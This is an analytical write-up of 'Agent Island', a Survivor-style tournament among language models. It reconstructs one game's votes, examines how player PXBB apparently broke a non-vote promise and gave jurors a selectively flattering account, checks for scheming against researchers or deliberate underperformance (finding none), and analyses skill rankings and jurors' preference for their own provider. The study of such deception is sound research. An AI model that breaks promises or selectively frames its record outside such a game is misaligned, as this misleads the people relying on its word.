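| Voter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
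|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PXBB | FDDZ (said) | QSZX (said) | QSZX | FDDZ (said) | ZJLW (said) |
| XTFR | WGWF (said) | QSZX (said) | QSZX | FDDZ (said) | ZJLW (said) |
| ZJLW | WGWF (said) | HQKM (said) | QSZX | unknown | unknown |
| FDDZ | unknown | HQKM (deduced) | ZJLW | unknown | out |
| QSZX | HQKM (said) | HQKM (said) | XTFR | out | out |
| HQKM | unknown | QSZX (deduced) | out | out | out |
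| WGWF | unknown | out | out | out | out |
| **Eliminated** | WGWF | HQKM | QSZX | FDDZ | ZJLW |

That accounts for 19 of the game's 25 elimination votes. The two deduced votes come from round 2, when HQKM and QSZX apparently tied on three votes each and HQKM lost the draw. Players can't vote for themselves, so HQKM must have voted against QSZX. XTFR and PXBB both admitted to casting the other two votes against QSZX, which leaves ZJLW, QSZX and FDDZ as the three who voted against HQKM.

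The deduction fails if XTFR or PXBB falsely claimed to have voted against QSZX, but neither had an obvious reason to do so. QSZX was still in the game when they made the claims and could have taken revenge.

The vote records for the other rounds are less complete. WGWF left in round 1 with two to four votes. QSZX left in round 3 with three of the five votes. In round 4, at least two of the four players voted for FDDZ, which could have been a clear majority or another draw, depending on the missing ballots. In round 5, XTFR and PXBB both voted for ZJLW, so ZJLW's own vote made no difference.

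### PXBB's promise to QSZX

In round 3, PXBB started a sidebar with QSZX by admitting that it had voted against QSZX the round before. According to QSZX's ballot, the two then agreed not to vote against each other that round. QSZX suspected PXBB and XTFR of working together, but it voted against XTFR and gave the agreement with PXBB as a reason. PXBB voted against QSZX.

If QSZX described the agreement correctly, this was a betrayal. There are decent reasons to believe QSZX. Players don't see one another's ballots, so QSZX wasn't writing its explanation to impress a rival. QSZX had also said in its speech that PXBB knew QSZX had asked about PXBB's "other non-vote agreements", which implies that the two of them had one. PXBB heard this before voting and didn't dispute it in its ballot.

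PXBB was the only player who didn't mention an agreement when explaining its round 3 vote. It wrote only about the faults in QSZX's speech. The other four players all referred to their pacts. FDDZ noted that voting for PXBB would break an understanding from round 2, though it wasn't sure the understanding still applied.

PXBB's best defence would be that its promise had exceptions. XTFR told the group that its own pacts that round, including one with PXBB, had exceptions for evasion, contradiction and chaos, and PXBB may have offered QSZX similar terms. In its ballot, PXBB accused QSZX of "paranoia framing" and of risking a split vote, which might loosely count as chaos. But PXBB had already voted against QSZX for much the same fault in round 2, so it would have been promising not to vote against QSZX except for something it already thought QSZX did.

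The vote also helped decide the result. Without it, QSZX would have had two votes and XTFR and ZJLW one each, so PXBB could have forced a draw by voting for XTFR or ZJLW. That makes the betrayal look more like strategy than like a model acting out a television plot, although one vote is very little evidence.

### Did PXBB plan it?

PXBB also deceived QSZX if it never meant to keep the promise, but not if it changed its mind after hearing QSZX's speech.

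The timing is somewhat suspicious. QSZX had just been questioning PXBB in private about its alliances. PXBB then spoke before QSZX that round, and its speech warned against anyone who focused on "partnership disclosure-policing", meaning making an issue of who had told whom about their alliances. PXBB may have been leaning towards voting for QSZX before QSZX spoke publicly. But if PXBB had wanted to hide that plan, it probably wouldn't have announced a rule that so obviously pointed at QSZX.

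An experiment can separate these possibilities by recording each model's plan before it makes a promise. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five models played six economic games. In each round, each model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. A broken announcement counted as premeditated if the model's plan was already to announce one thing and do another. In the settings where models broke their announcements most often, more than 90% of the breaks were premeditated by this measure. But in a game where one player has to volunteer for a penalty or everyone loses, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's broken announcements were premeditated.

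Players in Agent Island aren't asked for a plan before a sidebar, so PXBB's vote could be of either kind. Shi and colleagues caution that even a written plan doesn't prove what a model intended.

A third possibility is that PXBB never weighed the promise. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), which tested models in one-off games with public promises, found that when models broke a promise, their written reasoning usually showed no sign that they knew they were doing so. The paper describes this as closer to unreflective pursuit of a payoff than to deliberate deception. PXBB's ballot would fit that description well, but it would also fit a player that remembered the promise and preferred not to mention it.

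QSZX may also have taken the agreement as a firm promise when PXBB meant it as something more like a default. PXBB called its agreements "guardrails" and insisted they were "not a voting bloc". Shi and colleagues found that some models treat an announcement as binding while others treat it as cheap talk, a term for statements that have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody.

Something similar happened to FDDZ, whatever PXBB intended. PXBB voted against FDDZ in round 1, told FDDZ so, reached an understanding with it in round 2, and voted against it again in round 4. The same sequence took only two rounds with QSZX. In both cases, admitting the earlier vote seems to have helped PXBB gain the trust of a player it later voted out. QSZX explained on its ballot that the two made their agreement after PXBB had been "direct" about that vote.

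### More promises than PXBB could keep

By round 3, PXBB seems to have had some kind of agreement with all four other players. It told the group it had made non-vote pacts "with multiple people", and each of the others mentioned one.

| Agreement | What the players said about it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| XTFR and ZJLW, round 1 | No votes against each other that round, and a common target | Kept: both voted for WGWF |
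| FDDZ and QSZX, from round 1 | No votes against each other | Kept until QSZX left |
| FDDZ and PXBB, from round 2 | FDDZ unsure whether it lasted beyond the round; PXBB said it had exceptions | PXBB voted for FDDZ in round 4 |
| PXBB and QSZX, round 3 | No votes against each other that round, by QSZX's account | PXBB voted for QSZX the same round |
| XTFR and PXBB, round 3 | Exceptions for evasion, contradiction or chaos | Neither ever voted for the other |
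| XTFR and ZJLW, renewed in round 3 | The same exceptions | Kept that round; XTFR voted for ZJLW in round 5 |
| ZJLW and PXBB, mentioned in round 3 | ZJLW called it a guardrail | PXBB voted for ZJLW in round 5 |

If all of PXBB's agreements were in force in round 3, any vote would have broken one. Only a vote against FDDZ might not have broken an agreement, because FDDZ's understanding with PXBB may have expired.

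FDDZ and QSZX had the clearest agreement in the game and kept it, but QSZX went out third and FDDZ fourth. The player who made the most promises won. Loyalty did not always lead to early elimination, since XTFR and PXBB were loyal to each other throughout and both reached the final.

### XTFR's vote against ZJLW

XTFR and ZJLW made the only deal printed from the game, in a round 1 sidebar. They agreed not to vote against each other that round and to vote together against whoever gave the weakest speech. ZJLW also promised to get in touch after the speeches to "compare notes", but it couldn't have done so before the vote, because the vote comes straight after the speeches.

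Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise like this empty because nothing in the speaker's set-up would allow it to do what it promised. Their examples are chatbots that offer to remind a user of something tomorrow, although they will not run again until the user writes. Unlike a broken promise, an empty one was impossible to keep from the start. ZJLW had probably misunderstood the order of play, and no harm came of it, since XTFR and ZJLW both picked WGWF without conferring.

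They renewed the agreement in round 3, with exceptions for evasion and chaos. In round 5, with three players left, XTFR cast the decisive vote to eliminate ZJLW. If XTFR had voted against PXBB instead, ZJLW would have received only one vote and could have left only through a draw.

XTFR then presented this vote to the jury, which included ZJLW, as proof of good character. It said it had always kept an exception for "disqualifying behavior" and had voted against ZJLW despite their strong ties, and it called its play "rule-first, not loyalty-first". But its stated reason for the vote was that ZJLW's last speech had been "slightly less operational" than PXBB's. That is not evasion, contradiction or chaos, so if the round 3 terms still applied, XTFR broke them by its own account.

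It isn't certain that they did. The pact in round 1 covered only one round, and ZJLW and XTFR both spoke of renewing it in round 3, which suggests that they expected agreements to lapse. They may not have renewed it again. XTFR also told the jurors it had said publicly that its standards came before its relationships. If it had made this clear to ZJLW, the pact gave ZJLW almost no protection, because XTFR could still vote against ZJLW for giving the weakest speech, which is the reason players in this game usually give for their votes anyway.

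PXBB may also have broken an agreement with its vote in round 5. ZJLW had mentioned guardrails with both XTFR and PXBB, so all three remaining players may have had agreements with one another. If all those agreements still held in round 5, each player had to break one. PXBB didn't mention an agreement when it explained its vote to the jury. It said it voted to eliminate ZJLW because ZJLW's standard for choosing between the last three players was more circular and more self-serving than XTFR's.

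XTFR's vote was a betrayal only if the pact was still in force, and there is no good evidence that XTFR deceived ZJLW. XTFR kept the pact in rounds 1 and 3, when ZJLW's vote was useful to it, so it may have been sincere or may have been waiting for a chance to break it.

### The accusation of secret coordination

In round 3, QSZX spoke last and pointed out that PXBB and XTFR had called the same thing a red flag in nearly the same words. QSZX called this "coordination pretending to be principle", an accusation that news coverage quoted. On its own, the line sounds like a player exposing a conspiracy.

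But PXBB had already told everyone about its pact with XTFR. Three speeches earlier, it had said, "XTFR and I explicitly aligned on a simple trigger", and then explained that they would be wary of anyone who cared more about policing disclosures than about concrete standards. In its ballot, QSZX quoted the second half of that sentence as evidence of coordination but left out the first half, in which PXBB admitted to coordinating. XTFR had also told the group about its pacts with PXBB and ZJLW.

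QSZX was right that PXBB and XTFR were coordinating but wrong to suggest that they had hidden it. XTFR was a little less open than PXBB, because it presented the trigger as its own standard without saying that it had agreed on it with another player. PXBB had just told the same audience about the agreement, so XTFR's omission is unlikely to have deceived anyone.

Similar wording would have been weak evidence without PXBB's admission. Players hear the earlier speeches, and XTFR spoke straight after PXBB, so it could have copied the phrase from PXBB's speech. The players also shared much of their vocabulary. Four of the five, including QSZX, used some form of "audit" in their speeches that round.

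The voting record is better evidence. XTFR and PXBB voted alike in every round from 2 to 5. The chance of that would be 1 in 600 if both had voted at random. It would be 1 in 24 if they had agreed only to never vote against each other and otherwise chose at random, because such a pact leaves only one possible target in round 5. A shared rule about what to penalise would raise the chance further. Finalists are also more likely than most pairs to have voted alike, since players who do so tend to survive. The agreements that PXBB and XTFR openly described are therefore enough to explain the pattern without a secret list of targets.

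The one hint of a prearranged vote is on ZJLW's round 3 ballot, where it wrote that voting for QSZX matched its "post-pitch sync lean (QSZX > FDDZ)". This looks like a ranking of targets for a joint vote with XTFR. The two couldn't talk after the speeches, so ZJLW may have worked out the ranking alone, or they may have agreed on it in their sidebar before the speeches began. If they agreed on it, XTFR would have deceived the group, because it had assured them that its pacts weren't "pre-wired elimination scripting".

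The rule that PXBB and XTFR agreed on also suited their alliance, because it made complaining about alliances a reason to vote someone out. QSZX complained in round 3 and was voted out. By PXBB's account, FDDZ argued in round 4 that players whose speeches had the same structure must be a bloc, and FDDZ was voted out too. PXBB told the jury that suspicions like these couldn't be tested. That was unfair to QSZX at least, since anyone with the ballots can check whether two players vote together, and PXBB and XTFR did. But none of this was dishonest, because PXBB stated the rule in public and then followed it.

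ZJLW was less consistent. In round 3 it told the group that it had warned FDDZ about players who mirrored one another or hinted at a bloc. It then voted against QSZX, largely for making the same complaint about PXBB and XTFR, whose play ZJLW described as consistent.

### FDDZ blames the wrong player

In its round 3 ballot, FDDZ wrote that ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB formed a bloc that had cast all three votes against QSZX in round 2. FDDZ voted for ZJLW largely for this reason, calling ZJLW the bloc's "connective tissue".

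ZJLW had just told the group that it had voted against HQKM in round 2, and the vote totals support this. The third vote against QSZX came from HQKM, who had already left the game. ZJLW had helped to save QSZX, FDDZ's closest ally. If ZJLW had voted against QSZX instead, QSZX would have been eliminated by four votes to two, without a draw.

FDDZ had enough information to work this out. It had voted for HQKM, three players had voted for QSZX, and HQKM must have received at least three votes. If ZJLW had voted for QSZX, HQKM could have had no more than two. FDDZ seems instead to have assumed from ZJLW's pact with XTFR that the three always voted together. Its memory summary of the earlier rounds may also have been wrong.

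This is the only plainly false statement about a vote that Murphy printed. It wasn't deception, because FDDZ evidently believed it and wrote it where no rival would read it. It also didn't change the result, since QSZX would have been eliminated with three votes whomever FDDZ voted for. Someone who counted false statements in the logs without checking who could read them would still count it as a lie.

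### "You can audit it"

Forms of the word "audit" appear 13 times in the speeches and ballots that Murphy printed. PXBB used seven of them, five in its final speech. FDDZ never used the word, but told the group that its record of keeping its pact with QSZX was "verifiable".

The other players could not check this during the game. PXBB similarly described its sidebar with QSZX as "in the record", although only the two of them had seen it. The players' claims that can be checked against the printed material are true. XTFR and PXBB told the jury truthfully how they had voted in round 3, and ZJLW and QSZX were truthful about round 2.

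Players' statements about their own votes are the best place to look for lies in this game, because a player knows how it voted and the log records it. Most other claims are harder to judge. If a player calls a rival's speech evasive, the claim might be sincere, mistaken or invented, because nobody can say what the player thinks of the speech. *Four Bridges* (2026) avoids this problem by telling only one agent which room will kill whoever enters it. Researchers can then see whether that agent warns the others, lures one of them into the room or keeps quiet.

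*Four Bridges* also counts withholding a fact as deception when it leaves another agent heading for the deadly room. By a similar standard, PXBB's final speech is the most doubtful part of the game. PXBB reminded the jurors that it had admitted its round 2 vote to QSZX, and presented this as honesty that was "costly in the moment". It didn't mention agreeing afterwards not to vote against QSZX. If there was such an agreement, PXBB told the other jurors only the flattering part of what had happened, though it did list both of its votes against QSZX a few lines later.

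PXBB needed three of the five jury votes to win, and it had voted against every juror except WGWF and HQKM. If the software read all five ballots, at least one juror that PXBB had voted against must have voted for it. The appendix doesn't include the jury ballots, so readers can't tell whether QSZX forgave PXBB or whether any juror cared about broken promises. PXBB also had the advantage of speaking second, and used it to argue that it had taken more risks than XTFR.

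### Nothing here amounts to scheming

At worst, PXBB lied to a rival in a game that allows lying. It did nothing against the people running the game. No player in the printed material mentions a researcher, a developer or a test. No player appears to be playing badly on purpose either, which Murphy worried about in the proposal, although this would be hard to spot.

The ballot explanations would be a natural place to look for scheming, since only the researcher reads them during the game. A model would be misleading the researcher if it gave one reason for a vote there and a different one in its private reasoning. Readers can compare the two in the full logs that include the models' reasoning. PXBB's silence about QSZX is far from enough to show that PXBB misled the researcher.

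### One game out of 999

Murphy printed one of this game's 25 sidebars, five of its 25 elimination speeches, five of its 25 elimination ballots, both final speeches and none of the jury's votes. The paper calls it a sampled game but doesn't explain how the game or these excerpts were chosen. Another game might have contained an outright lie about a vote, or no broken promises at all.

Even if the appendix named the models, a single game would be poor evidence of which company's AI is trustworthy. Shi and colleagues found that the same model could be almost perfectly honest in one game and go back on nearly all its announcements in another.

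Some of these checks would be easy to repeat on the other 998 games. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 games that includes a version of *Survivor*, uses software to check whether a player who calls for a rival's elimination then votes for that rival, and compares the results with random play. Similar software could compare every claim about a past vote in Agent Island with the actual ballot. Promises would be harder to check because they have time limits and exceptions.

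The most useful missing part of this game's record is the round 3 sidebar between PXBB and QSZX. Murphy gives the game's ID, and the released logs contain the private messages and model names, so a reader could check whether PXBB made the promise, on what terms, and which model was playing PXBB.

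## What the ranking of 999 games measures

Murphy's ranking uses only who won each game. In the sample game, XTFR lost the final and WGWF left in the first round, but both count equally as losers. GPT-5.5 came first by a margin that luck can't explain. The order broadly follows general ability as measured by other tests, but models of similar ability rank differently by company, and Murphy didn't test why.

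### The winning formula

With λ (lambda) standing for a model's fixed skill, the Plackett–Luce formula that Murphy uses gives model i this chance of winning a seven-player game:

λᵢ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₇)

GPT-5.5's estimated skill is 5.64, so against six players of skill 1 its chance of winning would be 5.64 / 11.64, or 48%, compared with 14% if all seven were equal. Under the same formula, its chance would fall to 28% against the six best rivals that played at least 100 games and rise to 83% against the six lowest-ranked models.

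Only the ratios between skills matter, because doubling every skill would leave every chance the same. Murphy sets the scale with a prior, an assumption about each model's skill before it has played. The prior is a Gamma(1, 1) distribution, which is highest at zero, falls steadily and has an average of 1. It gives an untested model a 95% chance of having a skill between 0.03 and 3.69. The 49 published skills also average almost exactly 1, so GPT-5.5 has about 5.6 times the skill of the average entrant.

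### Estimating 49 skills at once

How much a win should count depends on how good the opponents were, but their skill has to be estimated from their own results against other models. Murphy handles this with a Gibbs sampler, which involves guessing some of the unknowns, using those guesses to guess the rest, and repeating. The method comes from a 2014 paper by François Caron, Yee Whye Teh and Thomas Brendan Murphy, who used it to study preferences among college degree programmes.

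It helps to imagine each game as a race. Each player's finishing time is random, and a player with skill λ takes 1/λ on average. The chance of finishing first then works out to exactly the formula above, and the winning time averages 1 divided by the total skill of everyone in the race. If the winning times were known, estimating a skill would be easy, since it would be roughly a model's wins divided by the total time of its races. Nobody actually raced, so the software invents the times and keeps revising them:

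1. For each game ℓ, it draws a winning time Z_ℓ from an exponential distribution whose rate is the players' total skill, Σλ, using the current guesses.
2. For each model i, it draws a new skill from a Gamma(1 + nᵢ, 1 + ΣZ_ℓ) distribution, where nᵢ is the model's number of wins and the sum covers every game it played.

The average of that second distribution is (1 + nᵢ) / (1 + ΣZ_ℓ). Murphy's software starts every skill at 1, repeats the two steps 2,000 times and discards the first 500 rounds because the arbitrary starting values may still affect them. A model's posterior mean skill is the average of its skill values over the other 1,500 rounds. The middle 95% of those values form its credible interval, the range that contains the true skill with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

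For example, GPT-5.5's published skill implies that the total skill in each of its games was typically about 13.5. The winning times would then average about 0.074 and add up to about 11.2 over its 152 games. GPT-5.5 won 68 of them, so its estimated skill is 69 / 12.2, or about 5.64.

A win adds 1 to the top of that fraction whoever the opponents were. Every game, won or lost, also adds time to the bottom, but less when the opponents are strong. A game with a total skill of 14 adds about 0.07 on average, and one with a total of 6 adds about 0.17. A model therefore gets a higher score for the same record against better players. OpenAI's o3 won 26% of its games and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won only 16%, yet their skills are almost equal, at 1.50 and 1.42. The scores imply that o3's opponents had an average skill of about 0.75 and Claude's about 1.24.

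The extra 1s in the fraction come from the prior, which has about the same effect as adding one win in roughly ten imaginary games to each model's record. This hardly changes the score of a model with 250 real games. But GPT-5.4 Pro played once and lost, so its score of 0.89 comes almost entirely from the prior. It ranks 20th, three places above Kimi K2.5, which played 199 games.

### Ignoring the order of elimination

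The Plackett–Luce model can use the full order of finish. It would predict the winner from seven players, second place from the remaining six, third from the remaining five, and so on. Each game would then supply six results instead of one. *Elimination Game*, a similar contest in which eliminated models also form the jury, rates its players by their finishing positions.

That would give more precise scores, but it would also change what they measure. A player that always reached the final and always lost the jury vote would get a high rating for coming second, whereas Murphy's scoring would give it close to zero. Which is better depends on whether you want to measure survival or winning. Counting only wins is reasonable, since Murphy designed the game around the tension between the two.

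The score doesn't show how a model wins. A random player would reach the final 29% of the time and win half of those finals. GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games. It might have reached 90% of finals and won half of them, which would make it very good at avoiding elimination but no better than the other finalists at winning over a jury. Or it might have reached 60% of finals and won three quarters of them, which would make it good at both. The logs record every elimination, so anyone could calculate how often it reached the final and how often it won there.

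### GPT-5.5's lead

The table gives a selection of the 49 models.

| Rank | Model | Skill | 95% interval | Games | Wins | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.5 | 5.64 | 3.73–7.97 | 152 | 68 | 45% |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 | 3.10 | 2.07–4.57 | 249 | 77 | 31% |
| 3 | GPT-5.3-codex | 2.86 | 1.84–4.21 | 246 | 69 | 28% |
| 4 | GPT-5.4 | 2.52 | 1.69–3.60 | 254 | 68 | 27% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.07 | 1.38–3.05 | 268 | 58 | 22% |
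| 6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.88 | 1.25–2.78 | 270 | 56 | 21% |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 1.82 | 0.37–4.67 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.77 | 1.11–2.76 | 193 | 35 | 18% |
| 14 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.13 | 0.72–1.72 | 275 | 37 | 13% |
| 18 | Grok 4.20 | 0.98 | 0.61–1.48 | 278 | 32 | 12% |
| 20 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.02–3.35 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 23 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.81 | 0.45–1.33 | 199 | 21 | 11% |
| 28 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.59 | 0.35–0.95 | 289 | 22 | 8% |
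| 42 | DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 0.26 | 0.05–0.65 | 52 | 2 | 4% |
| 47 | o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.00–0.57 | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 49 | Qwen3 235B Thinking | 0.14 | 0.00–0.50 | 32 | 0 | 0% |

If winning were pure luck, GPT-5.5 would have won about 22 of its 152 games. It won 68, which is more than ten standard deviations above that. OpenAI's four leading models filled 13% of the seats in the tournament and won 28% of the games.

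The order of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 is clear even though their intervals overlap, because the interval for the difference between them runs from 0.85 to 4.61 and doesn't include zero. Murphy also expresses this confidence with Cliff's δ, the probability that one model is better than another minus the probability that it is worse. For GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.2, δ is 0.996, which means a 99.8% probability that GPT-5.5 is the better player. For GPT-5.2 over GPT-5.3-codex, δ is only 0.312, a probability of about 66%, so their order could easily be reversed.

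Murphy also publishes head-to-head win rates. GPT-5.5 should beat GPT-5.2 64% of the time, GPT-5.3-codex 66%, Kimi K2.5 87% and DeepSeek R1 96%. GPT-5.2 should beat GPT-5.3-codex 52% of the time. No two-player games took place, so these are predictions from the formula. The 64% also means that when GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are in the same seven-player game and one of them wins, the winner should be GPT-5.5 about 64% of the time. The formula implies that this share is the same whoever the other five players are. Jurors' preference for models from their own provider suggests that this isn't quite right.

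Twenty-four of the 49 models played fewer than 100 games, so their exact ranks mean little. GPT-5.2 Pro ranks seventh after winning two of its five games, but the interval around its estimated skill includes values that would place it anywhere from second to about 39th. The two Pro models may have played so few games because of their cost.

Some evidence suggests that the scores are reliable for models that played more games. A preview and the final release of Gemini 2.5 Pro competed under separate names, and their skills were estimated at 0.84 and 0.73, a difference well within the margin of error. A better check would be to estimate the skills from half the games and use them to predict the winners of the other half. If players with a predicted 40% chance won about 40% of the time, the formula would describe the game reasonably well even though its assumptions aren't strictly true.

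### Is it just general ability?

The simplest explanation for the ranking is that smarter models win. Epoch AI's index of general capability combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, which is about 126 for the original GPT-4 and about 159 for GPT-5.5. The index covers 41 of Murphy's 49 models. For those 41, the rank correlation between the index and the game ranking is 0.78, where 1 would mean the orders were identical and 0 that they were unrelated. For the 23 of those that played at least 100 games, it is 0.83.

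That is a close match, given how noisy both lists are. GPT-5.5 is first among those 23 on both. Newer models also tend to score higher than older ones from the same company, as you would expect if general ability matters. Claude Opus rose from 1.64 to 1.88 to 2.07 over versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and DeepSeek's models rose from 0.26 for R1 to 0.56 for V3.2 and 1.77 for V4 Pro. Exceptions include Kimi K2.5, which scored lower than the older Kimi K2 Thinking, and GPT-5.4, which scored lower than GPT-5.2, but neither difference is large enough to be sure of.

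General ability doesn't fully explain skill in the game, however. Eight of the models that played at least 100 games have index scores between 153 and 157, but their skills differ by a factor of three.

| Model | Company | Epoch AI index | Skill in Agent Island |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 153.8 | 3.10 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 156.2 | 2.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 156.3 | 2.07 |
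| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 155.6 | 1.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 153.4 | 1.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 155.1 | 1.13 |
| Grok 4.20 | xAI | 154.3 | 0.98 |

The models' win rates cluster by company. OpenAI's three models together won 29% of their games, Anthropic's three won 20%, Gemini won 13% and Grok won 12%. If company made no difference, eight models would fall into such neat groups only about 2% of the time. This evidence is only suggestive, because the set is small and two of the companies have one model each. But something about how each company trains its models, separate from how capable they are, seems to affect their chances in this game. Some of OpenAI's advantage may come from having OpenAI jurors.

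Differences between companies can't fully explain the results either. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, and their index scores are nearly the same, at 147.1 and 146.5. In Agent Island, o3 won 12 of its 46 games and o4-mini won none of its 30. If they were equally good and faced similar opponents, a gap this large would occur only about once in 800 tries.

Perhaps small models do well on the kinds of tests in the index but lack something the game requires. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini also rank much lower in the game than on the index. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 3 mini, which are also small, rank higher in the game than on the index, so small size doesn't reliably predict a drop in rank.

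### Style, rules and memory

The differences that general ability doesn't explain might come from social skill, such as knowing whom to trust and how to persuade them, or from something more mundane.

Models may prefer long, confident, neatly laid out speeches, whatever the argument. In the sample game, both finalists addressed the jury in numbered sections with headings. Every company's models have a recognisable way of writing, so a shared preference for one style could produce the split by company. A model with that style would win votes from other models without understanding them any better. Whether this counts as persuasion depends partly on the definition, since people also respond to presentation, but the advantage probably wouldn't carry over to an audience with different tastes.

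Differences in rule-following are more likely to explain the bottom of the ranking than the top. In the funding proposal, Murphy noted that free models "tend to struggle with following game rules". Players must write their votes in a form the software can read, and a model that doesn't presumably loses its vote. Technical failures could have a similar effect, because Murphy later dropped some models whose providers were unreliable, but their games still count. The logs record whether the software could read certain votes, so a researcher could check whether models such as o4-mini lost because they were unpersuasive or because their votes were unreadable.

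Memory probably affects results throughout the ranking. In the sample game, FDDZ blamed the wrong rival for a vote, a mistake that a model with accurate notes is less likely to make. Memory is arguably part of social skill, since politicians need to remember who supported them. But a company could improve a model's memory with better note-taking software without making the model more persuasive.

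Murphy's results can't distinguish between these explanations. No people played, so nobody knows whether an ordinary person would beat GPT-5.5 or come last. Murphy also didn't compare the scores with any other measure of social skill.

Agent Island's scores evidently don't measure a general talent for beating other AI models, since results from a different contest suggest that the order depends a lot on the game. *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You* (Liang, 2026) describes 30 games of a battle royale, a video game in which the last player alive wins, among eleven language models. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 of them, although it had won only one of its 34 games in Agent Island and ranked 43rd there. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ranked 12th in Agent Island, kept proposing alliances in the battle royale and telling rivals where it was. Liang works for OpenRouter, which sells access to models, and 30 games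 is a small number, but eleven equal players would each have won only about three.

### Separating the explanations

A researcher could test the explanations by restarting saved games from the middle. They would take 200 games at the point where five players are left and replace one player with GPT-5.5, then Kimi K2.5, then other models, while keeping the other four players the same. Each replacement would get the same accurate notes on the earlier rounds, and players would vote by choosing a name from a menu, so that nobody loses a vote by writing it badly. If GPT-5.5's advantage disappeared in this test, it had probably come from memory or rule-following.

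If the advantage remained, the next step would be to split the player's job between two models. In some games GPT-5.5 would write the messages and speeches while Kimi K2.5 chose whom to vote for, and in others they would swap. If the team did well only when GPT-5.5 did the writing, that would suggest the advantage lies in persuasion, and if it did well only when GPT-5.5 did the voting, the advantage would lie in strategy.

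To test for the effect of style, a third model could rewrite everyone's speeches to the same length and layout without changing their arguments. If GPT-5.5 still did better when it wrote the originals, its arguments must have been better. The rewriting model might accidentally improve weak arguments, so someone would have to check a sample of the rewrites. With five players left, a random player survives the round 80% of the time, and 200 games would be about enough to detect a rise to 90%.

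General ability would be harder to rule out, since cleverness may be what makes a model persuasive. Researchers could test whether Agent Island's scores add anything to ordinary benchmarks. They could measure how often a dozen or more models change people's minds in conversation, then see whether the game predicts those results better than Epoch AI's index does. If it didn't, there would be little reason to run the game as a test of persuasion, although the logs would still be worth studying.

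### Newer models

The ranking dates from early May 2026, and no revised paper or later leaderboard appears to be public. It could be updated quickly, since it includes GPT-5.5 (152 games) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (193 games), which came out on 23 and 24 April, less than two weeks before the paper. But other researchers can't easily add models without Murphy's software for running new games.

The models in the ranking are no longer the best available. By mid-June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 161.0 on Epoch AI's index, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 158.6, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. A model with a higher index score is likely to place higher in Agent Island, but the split by company makes this far from certain.

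Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released three weeks after the paper, would be a particularly good test of whether general ability decides who wins. Its index score of 158.3 is almost the same as GPT-5.5's. If general ability decides who wins, Opus 4.8 should have a skill of around 5.6 and win nearly 40% of its games against the models that were active in May. If it only continues the slow rise in skill across earlier Opus versions, it should have a skill of about 2.3 and win about 20%. Roughly 50 games would be enough to distinguish these two predictions.

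## Whether models vote for their own maker's models

OpenAI's models won more games than rivals of similar general ability, and favouritism among jurors may be part of the reason. Murphy found that jurors were 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from their own provider (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The game hides who made the finalists, so shared taste is a more likely cause than loyalty.

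### Comparing jurors on the same company's finalists

Murphy used only finals between models from two different providers. An OpenAI juror choosing between two OpenAI finalists has to vote for an OpenAI model, so its vote can't show whether it favors its own provider.

If OpenAI jurors vote for OpenAI finalists more often than for other finalists, they may be biased, or OpenAI's finalists may have given better speeches. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this comparison can be. Four families of open models judged pairs of answers, 9,312 times in all. By this comparison, Qwen judges favoured Qwen's answers by 16 points and Yi judges didn't favour Yi's at all, but Qwen's answers were also the strongest and Yi's the weakest. When the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their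 own family by 7.6 points.

Murphy's regression also compares different jurors on the same company's finalists. Each vote becomes two rows of data, one for each finalist:

yᵢⱼ = αₚ + β sᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is 1 if juror i voted for finalist j and 0 if not, and sᵢⱼ is 1 if the two have the same provider and 0 if not. The baseline αₚ is the chance that a juror from another provider votes for a finalist from provider p. β is the extra chance when juror and finalist share a provider, and εᵢⱼ is the error term. OpenAI finalists get an estimated 61.1% of votes from other providers' jurors. Adding the estimated β of 8.3 percentage points gives 69.4% from OpenAI's own jurors. A second version of the regression replaces β with a separate βₚ for each provider.

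Jurors in the same final hear the same two speeches, so five votes from one game are weaker evidence than five votes from different games. Murphy therefore clusters the standard errors by game, which also avoids treating the two rows from a single vote as independent evidence.

The regression has 3,601 observations. Murphy defines each one as a pair of juror and finalist, so each vote produces two observations and the total represents about 1,800 votes. This is a little puzzling, because the total should be even and 1,800 votes would fill only 360 finals. If finalists came from each provider about as often as winners did, roughly 800 of the 999 finals should have qualified for the regression. Murphy doesn't explain the difference, but the analysis code in the replication packet should show which votes were included.

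### Only OpenAI's preference is clear

The table shows how much more support each company's finalists got from that company's own jurors than from other jurors. The last column gives the pooled regression's estimate of their support from all other jurors.

| Finalist's provider | Extra support from own jurors | 95% interval | Support from other jurors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | +15.7 points | 10.2 to 21.3 | 61.1% |
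| Google | +10.4 points | −3.0 to 23.7 | 41.0% |
| xAI | +7.5 points | −2.1 to 17.1 | 40.8% |
| Anthropic | +3.7 points | −1.7 to 9.1 | 49.8% |
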